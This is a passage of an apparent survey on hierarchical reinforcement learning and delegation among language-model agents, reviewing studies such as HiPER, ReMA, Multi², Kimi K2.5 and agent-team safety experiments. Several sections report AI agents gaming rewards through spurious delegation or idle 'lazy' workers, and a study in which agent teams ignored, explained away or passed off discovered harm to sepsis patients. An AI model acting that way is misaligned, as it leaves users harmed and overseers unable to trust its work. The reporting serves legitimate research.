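The result of such a test also depends on what replaces the manager. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced a learned subgoal predictor with a rule that always picked the nearest subgoal, and the agent then struggled in a large maze. But the nearest subgoal may be one the agent has already passed, so the rule was probably a poor one to compare the predictor against.

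If the task is to reach a goal, the designer can test the manager by giving that goal directly to the worker. Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, trained a worker and a subgoal generator separately. On their hardest task, the same worker succeeded more than two and a half times as often with the generator as without it, so the subgoals must have made the difference. This test would be unfair to a worker that had practised only nearby goals.

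Giving the worker ideal subgoals shows how much a better manager could improve performance. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, kept HIQL's worker and replaced its manager with one that always chose the next maze cell on the shortest path. Success rose from below 20% on many of the mazes to around 90%, which showed that the worker was already good and the original manager was limiting performance. They traced the problem to the value function, whose estimates far from the goal often fell after a step in the right direction.

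In cube tasks, by contrast, Hyeon and colleagues found that HIQL's worker often failed even with perfect subgoals, so whether the manager or the worker is the weak level can differ between tasks. Supposedly ideal subgoals can also be too rigid. *From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026) took subgoals from successful demonstrations and gave them to a robot hand's worker in a fixed order. A learned manager did about as well and sometimes better, because it could adapt when the hand knocked an object out of place.

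### Keep the manager and replace the worker

If a manager has learned something general about a task, it should help a new worker learn. In their transfer test, the students froze a manager trained for 400,000 steps and paired it with a new worker on an arm with a weaker gripper and stiffer joints. This pairing did worst. A flat agent transferred to the new arm lost much of its reward at first but recovered to about 0.8. A hierarchy transferred with both levels adapted more smoothly and levelled off at about 0.7.

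This result suggests that the manager had learned little that was reusable, but the comparison was uneven because the other transferred agents kept their movement skills, while the new worker started untrained. The old manager may also have adapted to the old worker's strengths. A fairer control would pair another new worker with an untrained manager and train both pairs for the same amount of time. If the old manager is useful, its worker should learn faster.

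In *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization*, Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) found that adapting to a new task took less experience when they updated only the manager than when they updated the worker. This is evidence that the worker's skills are reusable, but not that the old manager, which was retrained, was useful.

### Check whether reaching subgoals predicts progress

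Designers often report how many subgoals the worker reaches. They should also check whether the task moves forward afterwards. This table uses invented numbers for 100 subgoals:

| Outcome | Subgoals | Followed by task progress | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Missed | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The worker reaches 90% of its subgoals, but this doesn't help, because progress is no more likely after a subgoal it reaches than after one it misses. If it reached all 100 and progress still followed 33% of them, about 33 would be followed by progress, compared with 34 now. The table doesn't show that missing subgoals helps, since one fewer success among the ten missed subgoals would lower their rate from 40% to 30%.

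The overall rates can also mislead if the worker misses subgoals mainly in certain situations. The same 100 subgoals might divide like this:

| Agent's position | Progress after reaching the subgoal | Progress after missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Far from the target | 16 of 70 (23%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

Reaching the subgoal now looks better than missing it, both near the target and far from it. The overall rates didn't show this because most misses happened near the target, where progress was easier. There were only two misses far from the target, so the designer would need more data to be sure. A more reliable method is to replace a random share of the manager's subgoals with other reachable ones and compare the progress that follows the original and replacement subgoals.

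The designer also has to allow enough time for progress to appear. In Ant Push, the ant first has to move away from the target, so a designer who measured progress after a few steps would judge a necessary subgoal useless.

### Tasks that favour a manager

Klissarov and colleagues expect hierarchy to help most on long tasks that can be split into reusable parts, especially when an agent faces many related goals. They expect less benefit on a single narrow task, and argue that difficulty alone doesn't make hierarchy useful, because a hard task may have no repeated structure to exploit.

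Results on long tasks partly support this view. Park and colleagues compared methods that learn from recorded data, and only those that combined a two-level policy with multi-step value updates made real progress on all four robot tasks. Enlarging a flat agent's networks up to 35-fold didn't solve the hardest task.

The case for related goals rests partly on Cristea-Platon and colleagues, who compared Director with the flat agent DreamerV3. Both learned about equally well to steer a four-legged robot to targets in a small square arena. The researchers then tested them without further training, using a reward that no longer guided the robot towards the target:

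| Test | DreamerV3 | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Original arena, targets reached per episode | 12 | 29.5 |
| Larger arena, targets reached per episode | 3 | 14 |
| Maze with one corner, success rate | 90% | 100% |
| Maze with two corners, success rate | 0% | 60% |

A test on the training task alone would not have shown this advantage. But Director was already far ahead in the original arena once the guiding reward was gone, so part of its lead may come from relying less on that reward rather than from reusing skills in new places.

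## Training language-model planners and executors

A language model can fill either role in a hierarchy. The manager (often called a planner or orchestrator) writes subgoals in words, and the worker (an executor or subagent) turns them into actions or answers. A designer can set up both roles without changing the model's weights by giving each role its own prompt.

Prompting small models to write subgoals doesn't reliably help them. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Without training, the model completed 8.3% of the tasks, and only 2.9% when the prompt told it to write subgoals. After reinforcement learning, agents using the same subgoal prompt completed 70% to 95%, depending on the training method. Training also brings back problems from earlier hierarchies, including collapse and rewards that the manager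 can exploit.

### One model that plans and acts

HiPER uses a single model as both planner and executor. At every turn, the model reads the task, its current subgoal and recent observations, then writes KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal and an action. After KEEP it must copy the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The subgoals therefore work like options, but the model can write any text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

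The model receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and a penalty of 0.1 for each badly formatted reply. It receives no reward for reaching subgoals, and nothing checks whether it has reached one before replacing it. In one run, its subgoal was to "find and cool a cup", but it switched to a new subgoal as soon as it had the cup, before cooling it.

As in option-critic, planning and acting both learn from the task reward, but HiPER calculates separate credit for each. It learns two value estimates. V_high(s) is the return expected if the model writes a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the return expected while it follows subgoal o. In their simplest form, looking one decision ahead, the three advantages are:

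- **Action:** the reward plus the value of the next state, minus V_low(s, o). The next state's value is V_low if the subgoal continues and V_high if the model switches.
- **Subgoal:** the reward collected while the subgoal lasts plus V_high at the next switch, minus V_high where the model chose the subgoal.
- **Switch or keep:** (q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)), where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability of switching.

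Suppose V_high is 4 when the model writes the subgoal "get a clean cup". It takes three actions and then switches in a state where V_high is 7. With no rewards on the way and no discounting, the actions receive this credit:

| Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to an empty shelf | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Find and take the cup | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Wash the cup | 6 | 7 | +1 |

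The subgoal's advantage is 7 − 4 = 3, so training encourages it while discouraging the wasted walk. Once the cup is clean, the old subgoal is no longer useful. If V_low is 5 at that point and the probability of switching is 25%, SWITCH has an advantage of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and KEEP has an advantage of −0.25 × 2 = −0.5.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with exact value estimates, the action advantages vary no more than those of a flat method, which should make learning less noisy. Accurate estimates also matter in practice. Shrinking the network that estimates values from 1.5 billion to 0.5 billion parameters lowered overall success from 95.3% to 87.5%, and success on tasks that require finding and placing two objects from 91.3% to 39.3%.

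They compared HiPER with three flat training methods. PPO learns value estimates, while GRPO and GiGPO compare several attempts at the same task. These are success rates in ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

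With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached a 97.4% success rate in ALFWorld, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO with the ordinary prompt. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rates were 83.3% and 75.2%. The same HiPER model passed 80% in ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

Part of this improvement comes from the subgoal prompt, which alone raised PPO's success rate by 13 points. Another part comes from a penalty that Peng and colleagues apply each time the model writes KEEP. They added it to stop the model from keeping one subgoal for a whole episode, which is one of the two ways options collapse. With the smaller model, the success rate was 76.6% without the penalty, 90.9% with a penalty of 0.1 and 95.3% with 0.3.

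Without the penalty, HiPER did worse than PPO with the same prompt. The results support the complete method, but they don't show that separate credit helps on its own. The penalty discourages collapse by encouraging switching, but it also encourages finishing quickly, because twenty KEEPs at 0.3 each subtract 6 points, more than half the reward for success. Peng and colleagues don't report how often a single subgoal lasted the whole episode without the penalty. With the penalty, switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off.

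This is the reverse of option-critic's deliberation cost, and it needs tuning too.

### A worker that stopped contributing

A hierarchy of language models can also collapse when one agent takes over the other's work. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a manager to write a plan and instructions for solving mathematics problems, and a worker to carry out the reasoning. Both learn mainly from whether the final answer is correct, with adjustments for things like format.

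In the basic version, the manager sends one set of instructions and the worker answers. The two agents are separate copies of the same model, and training alternates between them, updating one while the other is frozen. With each of three base models, this version scored higher on average than flat agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a second version, the agents can exchange several messages, and both roles use the same weights with different prompts to save computation.

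Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that the worker in the second version gradually stopped contributing. It often returned a blank message or repeated what the manager had written, leaving the manager to do almost all the reasoning.

Each agent's influence was measured by preventing the model from attending to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. If the next message doesn't depend on the blocked one, the predictions hardly change. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterward the worker had much less than the manager.

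Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the system scored 75.0% on a test of 500 mathematics problems before training and 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence, but the worker still contributed less than it had before training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Suppose two runs begin with the same messages and both reach the correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If the updates are otherwise equal, a decision in the shorter run has a weight of 1/2, compared with 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore favours decisions that end the conversation sooner. Early in training, runs with a lazy worker did have fewer turns.

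When both runs fail, the formula penalises the shorter one more, not less as they state, because a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by four. Their explanation therefore works only for successful runs. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it, which suggests another cause. One candidate is the reward, which is the same for a correct answer whichever agent did the work.

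Their full method also rewards messages that influence what follows. It averages the influence of similar messages from different runs so that the reward doesn't depend on one wording. The system still needs the reward for correct answers, because a confidently stated error can also change everything that follows. More exchanges also create a risk that the worker will be misled by its own earlier mistakes, so the method teaches it to discard its previous work and start again when that helps. The full method scored 78.4% on the same test.

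### Training the levels separately

Another approach trains each level by a different method or at a different time. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) uses a program to divide recorded GPT-4-Turbo runs into subgoals such as "Navigate to the kitchen". The planner learns to imitate these subgoals and is then frozen. The executor learns by reinforcement learning, first offline from the recordings and then by practising in the environment. During practice, a penalty limits how far it moves from what it learned offline.

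The planner receives no reward, so it can't learn from a subgoal that turns out not to help. The executor's reward depends on the task. In ALFWorld, it earns a reward of 1 when a program detects that it has completed its current subgoal. In TextCraft, a crafting game, it earns a similar subgoal reward plus the task reward for making the requested item. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments, it learns from the game's own progress score. When the system is in use, the executor itself decides when a subgoal is complete and the planner should choose another, so a mistake could make the planner move on too soon.

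Park and Kwon compared ways of training the two levels, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Tasks are "familiar" if they follow patterns from training and "new" otherwise. The ScienceWorld figures are progress scores, and the others are success rates.

| Planner | Executor | ScienceWorld, familiar / new | ALFWorld, familiar / new | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 60.5% / 28.2% | 49.6% / 42.4% | 22.5% |
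| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 48.8% / 22.0% | 53.6% / 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 57.6% / 30.5% | 56.2% / 52.6% | 18.0% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 67.6% / 30.7% | 57.9% / 56.4% | 35.6% |

The last combination did best in all five tests, although its lead over training both levels by reinforcement learning was under two points in two of them. Park and Kwon conclude that reinforcement learning is unstable for planning, but the evidence is mixed. When the executor learned by imitation, reinforcement learning made the planner worse in ScienceWorld and TextCraft but better in ALFWorld.

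The complete Multi² system outperformed all the other agents tested in 14 of 15 comparisons across three base models. The exception was on new ScienceWorld tasks, where Multi² scored 30.7% and Glider, an earlier hierarchy that mainly updates its planner during practice, scored 34.4%.

The hierarchy itself made a smaller difference. In another set of ScienceWorld tests, the full system scored 60.7% on familiar tasks and a flat agent scored 56.0%. Both levels of the full system use the same base model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the two levels shared one adapter, the score fell to 45.6%, below the flat agent's. Sharing weights isn't always harmful, since HiPER's two levels share all of them.

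Park and Kwon also examined failed runs in ALFWorld and attributed only 2 of 54 failures on familiar tasks, and 4 of 68 on new ones, to bad subgoals. This supports their decision to keep training the executor rather than the planner. But a planner could prevent some of the executor's failures by setting subgoals that suit what that executor can do.

*SCOPE* uses a large language model only once, to read 50 example runs from TextCraft and write two programs. One splits a run into subgoals, and the other checks whether the agent has reached them. A subgoal is a list of items the agent should have. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals are one birch log, then six planks, then the trapdoor. Two much smaller networks, with about 11 million parameters in total, learn to act as manager and worker.

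The manager and worker both start by imitating the examples. The worker then practises reaching subgoals in a simulator. Training ignores failed runs and reinforces the actions in successful ones, weighting each action by one divided by the run's length. The worker is then fixed while the manager practises. Each time the manager sets a subgoal, the simulator runs the worker. If the worker succeeds within a step limit, the manager continues from the resulting state. Otherwise, the manager's state doesn't change. Training reinforces the manager's subgoals only if the worker eventually makes the final item, and gives shorter sequences more weight.

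An unreachable subgoal therefore wastes one of the manager's turns, and the manager needs no separate penalty for missed subgoals. Fixing the worker also avoids non-stationarity. The results show how much the manager's choices matter:

| Version | Final item made |
|---|---|
| Manager trained on the language model's subgoals | 56% |
| Manager trained on subgoals written by hand | 58% |
| Fixed list of subgoals, no manager | 24% |
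| Flat agent | 28% |
| Manager trained on subgoals with a quarter of item names changed | 9% |

The fixed lists came from successful runs, so every subgoal was achievable in principle. But when the worker missed one, the plan stayed the same, and this version did slightly worse than the version without subgoals. The trained manager learned to choose subgoals that this worker could reach, which is good evidence that its choices contributed to the result.

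The last row shows the effect of subgoals that refer to the wrong things. Researchers replaced a quarter of the item names with others and used the same replacements in training and testing. The worker reached only 29% of its subgoals, and the system did much worse than the flat agent. When they replaced every name, success fell to 2%.

*SCOPE* also compares its system with ADaPT, a hierarchy that relies on prompting. ADaPT succeeded 52% of the time with GPT-3.5, 58% with GPT-4o and 0% with Claude 3 Haiku. With GPT-3.5 it took 164 seconds per game, while *SCOPE*'s system took 3. All three language models are now old, so this comparison is better evidence of how long prompting takes than of how well it works today.

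### Training an orchestrator to use subagents

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator model to give subtasks to several subagents at once. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, which decides when to create subagents and what to ask of each one. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training. Of the industrial systems covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), this is the only one whose developer has publicly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

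Moonshot froze the subagents to avoid unstable training and the credit-assignment problem described earlier. To save computation, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, is the task reward. The other two address two ways in which an orchestrator can fail to delegate properly.

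**Serial collapse.** The orchestrator does everything itself and never uses its subagents. The term r_parallel counters this by rewarding it for creating them.

**Spurious parallelism.** An orchestrator rewarded for creating subagents can increase its reward by creating many of them without dividing the work in any meaningful way. The term r_finish therefore rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that the subagents complete.

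The second correction may leave a smaller loophole, because an orchestrator could raise the completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end neither bonus can reward pointless delegation. Moonshot doesn't report how often the two failures occurred or any test with either term removed, so it isn't clear how much each correction helped.

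Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, measured in critical steps. At each stage, the system adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task involves reading 30 documents, at four steps each. The orchestrator needs one step to create any subagents and one to write the answer.

| How the orchestrator divides the work | Critical steps |
|---|---|
| It reads all 30 documents itself | 120 + 1 = 121 |
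| Ten subagents read three documents each | 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 |
| It creates 30 subagents, but one reads every document | 1 + 120 + 1 = 122 |

With a limit of 50, only the second approach would finish. The orchestrator therefore still has a reason to divide the work well after the two bonuses are gone. Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within the limit, such as searching many sources, but did not tell the model to delegate. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

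A later comparison, *SwarmBench* (2026), suggests that using more subagents at once doesn't guarantee an efficient division of work. It tested several models as orchestrators and measured how many subagents each ran in parallel and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. The models differ in many ways besides their training as orchestrators, so these results can't show whether Moonshot's rewards caused the difference.

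## What carries over to delegation among language-model agents

A language model that hands a subtask to another resembles a manager directing a worker. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call FeUdal Networks a potential template for agents that learn to delegate, because the manager learns which subgoals lead to reward without mastering the worker's actions. They expect this separation to make the manager robust to the details of how its worker operates. They also object that hierarchical reinforcement learning has no explicit way to handle a worker's failure.

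Earlier results count against both claims. Non-stationarity means that the manager's learning is sensitive to how the worker operates, and HAC's subgoal tests explicitly handle a worker's failures.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that most failures of learned hierarchies come from training, and many language-model subagents are never trained for the job. They receive a prompt, do the subtask and stop. A lesson from reinforcement learning applies to them only if the cause of the original failure is also present.

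### Workers that optimise the subgoal as scored

Training strengthens whatever raises a worker's score, so a worker can learn to exploit any gap between the score and the intended result, as the robot arm did when it learned never to grasp. A language model can learn to exploit a subtask score in this way only if it is trained on one. Moonshot kept its subagents frozen, and Peng and colleagues gave their model no reward for meeting subgoals. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward as zero at every intermediate step, followed by a score for the finished output. A model trained this way can exploit the final score but has no subgoal score to exploit.

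The lesson applies fully when designers do score subtasks. For example, if another language model rates each subagent's report, a subagent could raise its rating by writing reports that merely read well.

Freezing the worker removes the learned exploit, but a worker can still do exactly what it was asked and fail the user. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave language models questions that each required several separate facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In the others, an orchestrator that couldn't search passed items to executors that could. Both roles used the same model, but each executor started with a fresh context and returned only its final answer.

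One question included *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026. The orchestrator, GPT-5, asked its executor for the release year of a song with the same title, and the executor correctly answered 2015. The subgoal was wrong, and the executor did not exploit it. GPT-5 often added such details to its requests. When it specified whether a title was a book, film or song, it was right 76% to 93% of the time for older books, depending on the setup, but only 4% to 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended.

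These are average accuracies across four models and four sets of questions:

| Setup | Facts from before the training cutoff | Facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation didn't hurt every model; a small Qwen model did better in six of eight conditions when it had to delegate. The four models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may word their requests more carefully.

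A subgoal in ordinary language should give the worker a chance to notice a mistake, which a vector of numbers doesn't. In one case, however, GPT-5, acting as the orchestrator, asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The executor's searches found the correct work, a 2026 novel, three times, but it guessed 1913 and GPT-5 accepted the answer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may make agents reluctant to challenge a request. They use "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny, and warn that a wide zone lets small misunderstandings spread down a chain of agents.

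### Obedience and usefulness

The difference between obeying a manager and helping with the task matters whenever a subgoal can be wrong or incomplete, whether or not any training is involved. For example, the executor that looked up the song did exactly what it was assigned but contributed a wrong answer.

This limits contract-first decomposition, one of the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Under this rule, an agent delegates a subtask only if it can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divides the subtask further. The rule makes it easier to tell whether the worker did its job. But an agent can precisely verify a song's release year, so the rule wouldn't have caught GPT-5's mistake. Catching it requires checking the subtask against the user's original request.

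Delegation can look sensible without being useful. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), a trained orchestrator learned to create more subagents for more complex tasks and largely matched its plan to each task's structure, but it didn't necessarily outperform a single agent. *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing building energy, measures accuracy by whether its agents call the expected tools, in the expected order and with the right settings. These measures help locate errors, but a run could score well on all of them and still end with a misleading summary for the user.

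A manager also needs to find out when a worker has run into trouble. In the tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, websites sometimes refused access. Single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. The affected items may have differed between setups, but the researchers also found a plausible cause of the gap. A single agent can see that a site has blocked it and try another, whereas an orchestrator receives only the executor's answer. In one case, an orchestrator kept sending executors back to the same blocked site.

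Managers of robots have a similar problem when they can't tell a worker stopped by a safety constraint from one that lacks skill. A language model has the advantage of being able to explain what went wrong, but when Stojanovska and colleagues told executors to report failed searches, accuracy improved only a little. A worker that can report a failure may still not mention it, and the manager may not make good use of the report.

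### Private codes and idle workers

When two levels train together on the task reward alone, nothing requires their messages to keep a clear meaning or both levels to do useful work. The drift seen in option-critic can occur among language models only if training changes at least one of them. Agents that are only prompted can divide work badly, but they don't drift from one job to the next.

The evidence for idle workers is strong. ReMA's blank messages and CoDA's unused executor both appeared in systems trained mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

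The evidence for private codes is much weaker. Language models begin training with words that already have shared meanings, whereas FuN's vectors had none. This should prevent the confusion of early training, but a reward for the final answer does nothing to preserve those meanings later. In one run, Peng and colleagues' model dropped a subgoal before meeting it, so its words no longer accurately described what it would do, but this is far from a private code.

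Freezing the worker gives some protection, because the orchestrator has to keep writing messages that an unchanged model can follow. The orchestrator could still learn odd phrasings that happen to work on that model.

Using the same model as manager and worker gives them the same vocabulary, but they can still misunderstand each other because they see different information. They also share gaps in their knowledge, so when the orchestrator mistakes an unfamiliar novel for a song, the executor can't correct the mistake from memory. An orchestrator can also dispute a correct answer from an executor running on the same model. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, the executor correctly reported that a book came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators disputed correct answers in this way less than 1% of the time.

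### Telling the worker what the task is for

In reinforcement learning, giving the worker the task reward can improve performance, but it also gives the worker an incentive to ignore its manager's goals. Telling a language model the purpose of its subtask adds information without adding a reward. Whether this weakens the manager's control depends on how the model weighs the purpose against its literal instructions.

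Many language-model systems withhold a task's purpose from subagents simply because each agent has a separate context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write computer-checked mathematics. Its subagents can't see the orchestrator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator gives them. The effect resembles Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, except that the orchestrator decides each time what to pass on. *SearchSwarm* (2026) lists deciding what to pass on among the main skills of a good delegator.

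Mistakes in this decision can lead to worse results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, examined 292 builds by a system whose orchestrator delegates work such as coding. In 29 of them, the orchestrator had a detail that the subagent needed but didn't pass it on. On tasks about reviewing compliance, those builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest, though the builds with missing details may have been harder to begin with. The true number of such builds is probably higher, because the researchers blamed the subagent if the detail arrived after it had written the code.

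Such losses could add up along a chain of agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover loses 3% of the user's intent, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula doesn't account for later agents repairing earlier mistakes, which they might be able to do if they could read the original request.

Some designs therefore pass that request down. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) gives each lower-level orchestrator the original task and the relevant higher-level goals as well as its own objective. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original instruction in every agent's context. The paper first compares six common multi-agent designs with a single agent on 45 computer tasks. The teams went off track two to five times as often, nearly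 always by repeating something already tried. The paper's own system outperformed the alternatives tested, but it also changed how agents divide tasks, share results and check their work, so the improvement can't be credited to the shared instruction alone.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, ran a cleaner test in which they changed only the background information that subagents received. They used 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches and reading files. The percentages they report for each difficulty level correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

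| What the subagent received | Easiest (19 questions) | Middle (27) | Hardest (4) | Total (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| Instruction and the orchestrator's whole context | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| Instruction and selected background | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

These totals come to 84%, 84% and 92%, although the paper reports overall scores of 86%, 84% and 96%. By either count, passing on selected background did best, and passing on everything was no better than passing on nothing extra. The advantage is only four or five questions, so a larger test could give a different result. The result resembles the finding that a robot's worker did better with a compact goal code than with the raw state, because irrelevant detail also hurts performance.

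The experiment varied how much of the earlier work a subagent could see, but did not separately vary whether it was told the purpose. It also didn't measure whether better-informed subagents departed from their instructions more often. The claim that sharing the purpose weakens a manager's control therefore remains untested for prompted agents.

### When no agent checks the whole

Even workers that know the purpose may not act on it. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) reported that language models trained to behave well individually can behave badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why. It compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the project into eight parts, one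 for each coder. The coders shared files but couldn't message one another.

In one project, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition described in the task as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents knew they should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. In a second project, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

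The experiment therefore measured the agents' preference between goals more than their skill. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught by teams using Claude Mythos Preview was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a developer couldn't have predicted the gaps on one task from those on the other.

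Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts and record what the agents did, with supporting quotations. Agents in teams tested the complete program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that another agent should deal with it.

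Across the five models, the single agent's share of detected sepsis cases was 24.1 points higher than the team's. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12.4 points to 10.4. Teams using Mythos Preview never discovered harm on that task, yet they had the smallest gap. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well but the news results poorly. Even for sepsis, the adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control them.

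No coder received a reward for its own part during these experiments, so their behavior isn't a learned exploit of a subgoal reward. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment can be sensible, because an agent that exceeds it may also cause harm. The outcome resembles Dietterich's room with two doors, but the researchers could change who was responsible by editing the prompts, without changing any reward.

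They tried two main remedies. The manager could appoint one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to edit any file. It could also write a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the models:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
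|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well for sepsis on most models but made no clear difference to the news task. The specification didn't make agents test the program more often, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious instead. In separate consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's, though most of the other models had smaller gaps between team and single-agent scores to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

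The safety lead reduces the manager's control, since it can rewrite work that the manager assigned to someone else. Less intrusive changes did not close the gap on the sepsis task. These included having agents review one another's work, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.
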